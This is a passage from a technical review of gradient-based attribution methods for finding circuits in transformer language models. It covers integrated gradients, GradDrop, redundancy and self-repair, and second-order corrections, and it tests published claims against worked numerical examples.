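EAP-IG estimates something slightly different from the effect of patching one edge. It takes gradients at blended inputs, where all the other components are partly corrupted too, whereas in a patching experiment they start from their clean activations. It also loses completeness for components after the embeddings. Their activations generally don't move in a straight line as the embeddings do, but the score multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference as if they did. Suppose a component computes $h = x^2$ from the input $x$, and the metric is $L = h^2$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises both $h$ and $L$ by 1, but the gradient $2h$ averages $2/3$ along the path, so the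 score is $2/3$.

*CircuitKIT* says that EAP-IG is complete and describes its path as running between the corrupted and clean activations. *Beyond Patching* instead describes a path through the input embeddings, as in the original method. The claim of completeness fits only *CircuitKIT*'s description.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG scores with measured edge-patching effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The Pearson correlation was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than for ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP). However, EAP-IG's average errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's, and it ranked all the edges less accurately. It generally agreed better with the measured ranking only among the top 50 or so edges. Those edges matter most when choosing a circuit, which may explain why EAP-IG's circuits were often more faithful.

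Hanna and colleagues tested between 2 and 50 steps and found that the circuits' faithfulness changed little beyond 3 steps, so they chose 5 to be safe. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuit finding may not need an accurate integral, or that clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than an image and the all-black image often used as its baseline. The choice of points also matters. For the gap in the two-key example, EAP-IG's five points give $-0.779$. This is less accurate than the result from the four midpoints because the five points include the flat clean end and leave out the corrupted end.

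Marks and colleagues proposed the layer-by-layer version in 2024 for circuits of sparse features. It keeps earlier activations clean and moves all the outputs of one block together between their clean and corrupted values, so the components' scores add up to the effect of corrupting the whole block. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, notes that the compute required grows with depth. With five steps and a separate path for each of 32 layers, this version takes 160 forward and backward passes, compared with 5 for the input version. Neither version was consistently better at finding circuits.

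AutoCircuit, a software package by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, blends each component's current output with its corrupted output in all layers at once. The current output already reflects the corruption of earlier layers, so later components are more corrupted than the blending fraction alone would make them. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than this method on every task except IOI.

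A simpler alternative, which needs no intermediate points, averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs and multiplies by the activation difference. For a single component with everything else held fixed, this is exact if the metric is quadratic. In the earlier example with $L = a^2$, where $a$ falls from 3 to 1, the gradients are 6 and 2, and their average of 4 gives the true change of $-8$. The method is less accurate for a sigmoid, giving $-0.430$ in the two-key example. Still, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than this method on only one of their six tasks.

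### When the metric itself is flat

The zero gradient of KL divergence on the clean run, which rules it out for ordinary attribution patching, is a flat region in the metric itself. It occurs even if no attention head or neuron is saturated. Let $p$ be the model's original probabilities and $q$ its probabilities after a change. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = q - p,$$

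which is zero before any change because $q = p$.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.9. If patching a component lowers this to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 0. Patching moves the logit gap between the answers from 2.20 to 0. Halfway between, at a gap of 1.10, the right answer has a probability of 0.75, and the gradient at that point gives an estimate of 0.33.

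EAP-IG can therefore use KL divergence, which applies to any task and doesn't require choosing a particular wrong answer. The last step of EAP-IG still contributes nothing, since it uses the clean prompt. If the divergence grows with the square of the distance from the clean run, the average over five steps is 80% of the correct value. This reduces all scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

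### Adapting the path to the gradient

Many steps on a straight path may fall in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that for one edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model.

The path starts at the clean activation. At each step, the method measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output at the corrupted activation. It then moves the activation by one gradient step in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

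$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a') \rVert^2.$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the activation after $j$ steps, $G$ is the model's output as a function of that activation, and $a'$ is the corrupted activation. The final score multiplies the average gradient of the loss at these points by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

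The researchers compared the methods on circuits that left out 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges. A circuit's faithfulness is 0% if it performs no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts, and 100% if it matches the full model's performance on clean ones.

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-than faithfulness | Greater-than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
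| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP outperformed EAP-IG by 17.7 percentage points on IOI but only 2.2 on greater-than. It took almost five times as long, partly because it needs an extra forward and backward pass to construct each point.

These results show that EAP-GP can find better circuits, but not that it estimates patching effects more accurately. Gradients on a flat part of the path are correctly small, because the metric changes little there. In the two-key example, using only the steep points at gaps of 1 and $-1$ would give an estimate of $-1.57$, although the attention weight can't fall by more than 0.998. A proper integral along a curved path multiplies the gradient at each point by the step taken there, then sums the products. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference,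 so completeness no longer holds.

The path also may not reach its intended endpoint. Zhang and colleagues describe it as ending at the corrupted activation, but each step has a length of 1 regardless of how far away that activation is, so the fifth step need not land there. Adding steps lengthens the path rather than dividing it more finely, which may be why using more than five steps sometimes reduced faithfulness. The researchers suggest instead that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted input.

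### Activations the model never produces

Mueller and colleagues cite several papers that argue for activation patching because it sets a component to a value it would take on another prompt. Integrated gradients start and end at such real values, but the points in between may not correspond to any prompt. For example, no token has an embedding halfway between those of "John" and "Mary". The midpoint of two vectors of equal length at right angles is also about 29% shorter than either one, which makes gradients through a normalisation step about 1.4 times larger.

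For a single component, the exact integral equals the difference in the metric between the endpoints, so unusual intermediate activations do not bias it. If the metric rises sharply and then falls again along the path, the two changes cancel. Unusual activations can still cause errors in an approximation that uses only a few points, since one point might fall on the sharp rise.

When several components share a path, the intermediate activations also determine how the method divides the effect between them. For the metric $L = ab$, moving both features from 0 to 1 together gives each a score of 0.5. Moving $a$ first gives it a score of 0, because $b$ is still 0, and then moving $b$ gives $b$ the full score of 1. Both paths have the same endpoints and total, so completeness doesn't determine which division is right. A straight path treats the features symmetrically, but the model may never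 produce the state where both equal 0.5.

Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients avoids intermediate activations that no real prompt produced, because both gradients come from real prompts. The QK fix also avoids them, since it calculates the same attention weights as an actual patch of the query or key, but it only applies to components that feed directly into the attention softmax. For saturation anywhere else, a researcher who doesn't trust the intermediate activations can ablate the component directly.

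## Cancelling effects and redundant components

A gradient score can be near zero even when nothing in the model is saturated, because a component may raise the metric along one path and lower it along another. A small error on either path can then be larger than the difference between the two effects. When two components can do the same job, removing either one changes little. A gradient score can therefore predict both ablations perfectly and still rank both components low, although removing them together would destroy the behaviour.

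### When opposing paths nearly cancel

Suppose a component contributes 1.00 to the metric directly and $-0.90$ through a later layer, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct part but overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$. The 10% error in one part makes the total ten times too small.

The relative error in the total equals the relative error in the indirect part times the ratio of the indirect part to the total, here $10\% \times 9 = 90\%$. A 12% error would reverse the sign. A 10% error in the other direction would give an estimate of 0.19, which does less harm because ablating the component would correct it.

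Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation between direct and indirect effects as the second main source of false negatives in attribution patching, after saturated attention. Recomputing the attention weights doesn't remove this problem, because the error can come from any nonlinear operation on the indirect path.

### GradDrop

Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. In the product of Jacobians, this replaces the layer's factor with the identity, so the estimate leaves out every path through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ with layer $\ell$ dropped and $L$ is the number of layers, the score on one pair of prompts is

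$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but dropping the component's own layer always gives zero, so the formula divides by $L - 1$.

In a model with 12 layers, the component in the example would get these estimates:

| Dropped layer | Number of layers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own layer | 1 | 0 |
| The layer on the indirect path | 1 | 1.00 |
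| Any other layer | 10 | 0.01 |

The score is $(10 \times 0.01 + 1.00 + 0)/11 = 0.10$. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence. In a 24-layer model, the same component would score 0.05. If the gradient had been exactly right, the score in the 12-layer model would have been 0.18, nearly twice the true effect. GradDrop keeps components with large opposing effects from falling to the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't estimate the total effect more accurately in general.

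Components without opposing paths keep roughly the same score under GradDrop. If only two later layers matter to a component in a 12-layer model, dropping any of the other nine leaves its estimate unchanged, so its GradDrop score is at least $9/11$ of its ordinary score. Kramár and colleagues also consider large overestimates unlikely, because they would require a lot of cancellation between paths.

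GradDrop cannot separate paths that run through the same layer. Suppose a component at an early token position affects the output only through two heads in one later layer, with contributions of $1.00$ and $-0.90$. Dropping that layer removes both contributions, and dropping any other layer leaves both in place, so the GradDrop score is no higher than the ordinary estimate.

The method adds $L$ backward passes, all from the same forward pass. Reusing results reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$, because dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients at later layers. For 32 layers, that is 16.5 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 33 forward passes. This extra compute brings no benefit if all the important components are already at the top of the ranking.

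To check whether cancellation had caused the errors, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example. For the three most badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts in Pythia-12B, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, and 0 among all neurons, since most are at earlier token positions and have no direct effect. The two high ratios are consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, but its indirect effects through different layers may have cancelled each other.

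Averaging over prompts makes GradDrop less necessary, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt usually don't on another. Suppose the direct effect is always 1.00, the indirect effect is $-0.90$, $-0.70$ and $-0.50$ on three prompts, and the gradient overestimates the size of each indirect effect by 10%. The estimated total effects are then 0.01, 0.23 and 0.45, which average 0.23. The true average is 0.30, so the error is 23%, compared with 90% on the first prompt alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop only for single pairs of prompts.

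They also leave GradDrop out of their method for edges. If the two paths in the example leave the component through different edges, one edge scores 1.00 and the other $-0.99$, so both are easy to find.

### Two components that can do the same job

Suppose two components can each supply the right answer, and the metric is

$$M = 1 - (1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their outputs, both 0.9. If these were independent probabilities of success, $M$ would be the probability that at least one component succeeds, here 0.99.

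The derivative of $M$ with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 0.1$, so gradient times activation is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers $M$ from 0.99 to 0.90, which is also a change of 0.09. The estimate is exact because $M$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, and the same holds for $b$.

| Removed | Gradient estimate of the drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.09 | 0.09 |
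| Second component | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The missing 0.81 is a second-order effect. Multiplying out the brackets gives $M = a + b - ab$, whose matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing both components changes the outputs by $\delta = (-0.9, -0.9)$, so

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta = -0.18 - 0.81 = -0.99.$$

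The correction comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how one component's gradient changes when the other's output changes. The diagonal entries are zero, so a second-order correction for each component separately would change nothing.

Averaging the gradient along a shared path does include the cross term. If both outputs fall from 0.9 to 0 together, the gradient for each rises from 0.1 to 1 and averages 0.55, so each component scores 0.495 and the two scores add up to 0.99. Neither score matches the drop from removing one component alone, but both show that the components matter.

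With three such components, removing any one of them lowers the metric by only 0.009, while removing all three lowers it by 0.999. The single effects add up to 0.027, and the interactions between pairs add 0.243. The remaining 0.729 appears only when all three are removed, so testing every pair would still miss most of the joint effect.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing one component of a language model often changes what later components contribute. Wang and colleagues saw this in the backup heads of the IOI circuit. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced an attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared each later layer's direct effect on the top-ranked token before and after the replacement.

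When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, a response called the Hydra effect. Many late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the top-ranked token in the intact model, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had seemed a possible cause.

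*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies the ablation of single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

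Part of the effect came from the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original factor, then with no other later component responding,

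$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in the normalisation factor therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Across many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the fractions were hard to measure.

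They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. Block B partly cancels block A in a similar way in the earlier two-block example.

### Whether the gradient includes the compensation

A backward pass includes this kind of cancellation when the neuron's response is proportional to the head's output, because the gradient includes both the direct path and the path through the neuron. The gradient also includes the first-order response of the normalisation, unless a researcher holds its denominator fixed.

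Gradient-times-activation can overestimate a component's total effect when a backup switches on only after a large change. Suppose a component outputs 1, and a later head contributes nothing until that output falls below 0.5, then contributes 1. Ablating the component doesn't change the final answer, so its total effect is 0. But the gradient at the clean activation doesn't reflect the backup, so the score is 1, which is the component's direct effect.

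Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) tested which kind of response is more common. They had four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their clean values to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other neurons and narrow directions in later layers contributed to the verdict.

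The contributions of 68 of the 81 later directions varied reliably and roughly linearly with the activation of the central neurons. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two further steps with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and adding a quadratic term made little difference. For 52 of the 68, the contribution increased as the central neurons' signal weakened, which is the pattern of self-repair. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested behaved the same way.

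Ahmad and colleagues conclude that most self-repair is a fixed response already present in the intact model, which suggests that gradients on a clean run should capture much of it. But they chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. The linear pattern also broke down when they pushed the central neurons beyond their activations on the matched statement. Zero ablation can push neurons that far too, depending on where zero lies relative to the two activations.

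Redundancy remains a problem even when the response is linear. In the two-component example, the second component adds $b(1-a)$, an amount that falls linearly as $a$ rises. When $a$ is 1, the second component adds nothing, so its gradient score and single-ablation effect are both zero. A gradient can therefore correctly predict the effect of removing the first component while giving the second, its backup, a score of zero.

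### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never matters, so no score calculated only from these three quantities in the intact model can distinguish them.

The IOI circuit comes close to this case. Ablating its three name-mover heads changed the model's preference for the right name by 0.28, from a margin of 2.57 before ablation. Ablating those heads together with eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 heads' separate effects.

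To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the two-component example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, removing the second component has no effect while the first is present, but an effect of 0.9 once the first is gone. The growth in the effect equals the sum of all the interactions between a component and the removed set, so this method doesn't need to test every combination.

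They tested how well different scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Model state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| Measured single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
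| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in corrected attribution patching score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in measured ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |

Measured effects in the intact model did no better than gradient scores, so the linear approximation is not the problem. GradDrop barely helped because it drops a layer's effect only from the gradient, while every component keeps its clean activation. When the intact and ablated models were compared, gradients worked almost as well as measured effects.

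To use this approach, a researcher must know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40. The test may also favour methods that compare the two states, because the original researchers identified the backup heads by how their direct effects changed after ablation.

### Direct or total effect as the target

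A component can contribute a lot to the output of the intact model but have a small total effect when ablated, if later layers restore most of what the ablation removes. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or the parts that compensate for its loss are responsible for the output in such cases. Rushing and Nanda find it unclear what the "true effect" of such a component is.

Kramár and colleagues accept that their standard, the total effect, may miss components with large direct effects. They still prefer it because the direct effect needs no gradient approximation and misses components that only supply information to later components. GradDrop's target lies between the total and direct effects, since it includes an estimate with each compensating layer left out.

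Compensation may matter less for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. A component with a direct effect of 1 and 70% compensation still has a total effect of 0.3, which may be far above that of most components. The risk of missing important components is greater when compensation is complete or varies enough between components to change which ones fall below a cut-off.

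The ablation itself may also cause some of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda removed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later attention or MLP block could compensate for its removal. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token, purely because the normalisation changed. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

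The total effect is the right quantity for predicting what one ablation will do, and the direct effect is the right one for describing what a component writes to the output in an ordinary run. Neither shows whether a behaviour can survive without a group of components, since testing that requires removing the group.

### A test on small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, argues that redundancy makes gradient attribution fail systematically. Ye trained four-layer transformers on two tasks, reversing and sorting integer sequences. Each model had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP blocks). Training sequences had 3 to 7 integers, and test sequences had 8 to 11. Ye measured a component's importance by how much mean-ablating it reduced the share of sequences the model got entirely right.

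For reversal, the rank correlation between gradient score and importance averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. For sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages. Ye calls components that gradient score ranks at least six places too high "Gradient Bloats", and those it ranks at least six places too low "Hidden Heroes". On sorting, 21 of the 35 attention heads that were Gradient Bloats were in the second layer, and 17 of the 31 that were Hidden Heroes were in the last layer.

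However, the score in this study is the norm of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Gradient times activation is a different quantity. If a head's output at position $t$ is $W z_t$, where $W$ is its output matrix, and the gradient there is $g_t$, then

$$\sum_t g_t \cdot W z_t = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

Gradient times activation multiplies each output weight by its gradient and adds up the products, while the gradient norm uses only the gradients. Ye acknowledges that the norm measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, and justifies using it as a common pruning heuristic. Ye cites Michel and colleagues, among others, to support this, but they used gradient times activation.

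The pattern across layers may also mostly reflect differences in gradient norms. On sorting, the average norms in the four layers were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052. Heads in the second layer would therefore tend to rank above those in the last even if the heads in both layers were equally important. The study doesn't show whether gradient times activation would have the same bias.

Ye's main evidence for redundancy is that ablating the overrated components together lowered sorting accuracy by 43.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.1 points for ablating one alone. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than expected from the individual results. But that figure compares the joint drop with the mean of the single drops, when it should be compared with their sum, which is what the joint drop would equal if the effects were additive. Ye doesn't state how many components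 each joint ablation removed, but it was probably about 3.5 per model, since there were 35 overrated heads across ten models. Additive effects would then produce a joint drop of about 11 points, and the measured drop is about four times that.

A fourfold excess still suggests that the components interact, but the result varied widely between models. In one model, accuracy fell from 73% to zero when Ye removed the components together, although removing them one at a time had almost no effect on average. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14, which is less than twice the average single drop.

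Accuracy can also exaggerate interactions. If the correct token leads by 1 logit and two components each contribute 0.6 to that lead, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. The components therefore appear to interact when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the logits add exactly.

Redundancy also doesn't explain why these components had large gradients. In the two-component example, redundancy makes each gradient small, because the other component can already supply the answer. In Ye's sorting models, removing the two most overrated components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, versus 13.9 for the two most underrated, although the results varied widely between runs. On this task, the gradient norm may therefore have predicted the damage from removing two components at once better than the single ablations Ye used as the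 standard.

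## Curvature in the later layers and how to correct for it

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays constant as a component's output moves to its replacement value, so its error in predicting a single ablation comes from changes in the gradient along that path. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed calculating the leading part of this error from second derivatives and adding it to the score. Four months later, they and a third author found that a few exact measurements can reduce the error more, with much less computing time.

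### The leading error term

The error of the estimate $g \cdot \delta$ is the rest of the Taylor series, which splits into a quadratic term with the Hessian $H$ and a remainder $\Phi$:

$$L(a+\delta) - L(a) - g\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{C}{6}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

The constant $C$ bounds how fast $H$ changes along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$. When $\delta$ is small enough, the quadratic term makes up most of the error.

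The metric $L = 3a_1 - a_2^2$ from the first section has no remainder beyond the quadratic term. At the point $(1, 2)$, the gradient predicts that setting $a_2$ to zero will raise the metric by 8. Adding the quadratic term, $-4$, gives the true increase of 4.

In the example of attention over two keys, the remainder is most of the error. Adding the quadratic term only brings the estimate to $-0.098$, but the true change is $-0.878$. The formula bounds the remainder at 10.7 here, but an attention weight can't change by more than 1, so the bound is of little use for large changes.

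Zhang and Wang checked the limit on real attention heads by calculating $H\delta$ at three points along each path and estimating $C$ from the differences. The limit held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss where $H$ changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of $C$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if each block after a head adds curvature. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth.

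### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from later parts of the network rather than the nonlinear function next to the component. Their evidence concerns MLP neurons scored before the activation function. In three model families, the metric's second derivative with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's second derivative, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%. They conclude that earlier fixes, including the QK fix, are incomplete because they are local.

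This comparison leaves out a factor. If $z$ is the neuron's input, $f(z)$ its output and $M$ the metric as a function of that output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''\,f'(z)^2 + M'\,f''(z).$$

The term with $M''$ is the later network's curvature, and the term with $M'$ is the local curvature. Zhang and Wang's local correction uses $f''(z)$ without multiplying it by $M'$, the rate at which the metric changes with the neuron's output. Their ratio therefore depends on the metric's units, and expressing log-probability in bits instead of natural units would raise every ratio by 44%. The correlation could also be low simply because $M'$ differs from neuron to neuron.

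Suppose $f(z) = z^2$, the later network multiplies the result by 0.1, and patching moves $z$ from 1 to 2. The later network is linear, so all the curvature is local. The true effect is 0.3, and the gradient predicts 0.2. Adding $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2 = 1$ gives 1.2, four times too large. Multiplying this term by the later network's derivative, $M' = 0.1$, before adding it gives 0.3. The failure of the published local correction therefore doesn't show that local curvature is unimportant.

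For these neurons, Zhang and Wang's own error rates suggest that most of the error comes from the activation function, not from the later network as they claim. In Pythia-410M, scoring neurons after the activation function instead of before it cut the median error from 35.2% to 4.3%, even though the later network is the same in both cases. Their claim is true almost by definition for attention head outputs, because a head adds its output to the residual stream linearly and every nonlinear operation comes afterwards.

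The QK fix is incomplete because it treats everything after the attention weights as linear, as Kramár and colleagues state. It corrects the scores of queries and keys, but Zhang and Wang tested head outputs, so their experiments don't show how much error remains where the fix applies. They also describe the fix as a linear approximation to the softmax, but the published method recomputes the softmax exactly.

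### Two backward passes

The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which standard software can calculate without ever building the matrix $H$:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $g$ with a backward pass, keeping a record of the operations that produced it.
2. Multiply $g$ by the fixed activation difference $\delta$ to get the single number $g \cdot \delta$.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to $a$, which gives $H\delta$.
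4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the original estimate.

In the example above, $g \cdot \delta$ equals $4a_2$ when $\delta = (0, -2)$. Its derivative is $(0, 4)$. The dot product of this derivative with $\delta$ is $-8$, and half of that is the correction of $-4$.

The quadratic term also makes KL divergence usable on the clean run, where its gradient is zero. In the earlier two-answer example, patching a component raises the divergence by 0.37, and the quadratic term predicts an increase of 0.22.

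### Overshooting and smaller steps

A second-order correction can make a good estimate much worse. Suppose the gap between the two attention scores starts at 2 instead of 6 and again falls by 8. The weight falls by 0.878 as before, and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.840. But the curve bends sharply at a gap of 2, so the quadratic term adds 2.559 to the predicted fall, bringing it to 3.399. The second derivative at the starting point doesn't capture how the curve flattens out as the gap keeps falling.

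Zhang and Wang's remedy is to divide the path into $K$ equal steps and recalculate both derivatives at the start of each one:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\,g_k\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H_k\,\delta\right].$$

Here $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian at $a + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$. Each step is $K$ times shorter, so the bound on its remainder is $K^3$ times smaller. Added over $K$ steps, the bound on the total error falls as $1/K^2$.

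For the gap that falls from 6 to $-2$, four steps starting at gaps of 6, 4, 2 and 0 give an estimate of $-0.949$, within about 8% of the true change.

Integrated gradients with four midpoints on the same path gave $-0.890$. This is closer to the true value and takes half as many backward passes, because each point requires only the gradient. The midpoint rule's error also falls as $1/K^2$, and its theoretical upper bound is a quarter as large for the same number of steps. The second-order method therefore has no general advantage in theory over integrated gradients with well-placed points.

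### Accuracy with and without the correction

The table below uses Zhang and Wang's error measure for the five heads with the largest true effects. By their count, attribution patching takes one backward pass per head, a single second-order step takes two, and five second-order steps and ten-point integrated gradients each take ten.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
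|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The correction worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one step overshot and more than doubled the error, while five steps reduced the error to slightly below its uncorrected value.

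At ten backward passes per head, the second-order method and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine model–task pairs. The second-order method was better on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and Wang report that on IOI in Pythia-410M, the second-order method had an error of 18.0%, against 18.5% for integrated gradients with 3.5 times as much compute. But integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with only ten points, so the second-order method came out ahead only because integrated gradients got worse with more points.

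The factual results are harder to explain. For a single head, integrated gradients should converge to the measured patching effect as the number of points grows, and Zhang and Wang treat them as the upper limit on accuracy. Yet in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients still had an error of 64%, and five second-order steps had almost the same error. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the measurement, curvature is probably not the main problem. The estimate and the experiment might be changing slightly different activations, or the metric might jump between the sampled points. The paper doesn't investigate the discrepancy.

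Estimates for the typical head improved far more. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median relative error over all heads from 4.1% to 1.1%. Across four models, it reduced this median by 72% to 90%. The paper's main text gives these figures as reductions in the top-five error, but they match its table of medians. For neurons scored before the activation function, one step lowered the median error to 11.7%, still well above the uncorrected 4.3% for neurons scored after it.

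The correction hardly changed that last figure, lowering it to 4.0%. Zhang and Wang say this is because the metric is nearly linear in a neuron's output. But heads started with a similar error, and the correction removed most of it. The neurons' remaining error may come largely from numerical rounding, which matters more when effects are tiny.

Better estimates of effect size did not greatly change the overall ranking of heads, and Kendall's $\tau$ rose by at most 0.015 in the settings where the paper compares it. But individual heads could move a long way. Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small, the IOI head that was badly underestimated in the earlier example, rose from 27th to 12th, although its corrected estimate was still only about half its measured effect.

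### Deciding which estimates to distrust

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of this term relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

A high score means a less reliable estimate. If the remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the error divided by the estimate. In the example with $L = 3a_1 - a_2^2$, both equal $4/8 = 0.5$.

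When the attention gap falls from 6 to $-2$, $\tilde R$ is about 4. This correctly indicates a problem, although the true error is 44 times the gradient estimate. When the gap falls from 2 to $-6$, $\tilde R$ is about 3, yet the gradient estimate is within 5% of the truth. $\tilde R$ can therefore be high even when the gradient estimate is accurate, and in such cases the correction makes the estimate worse.

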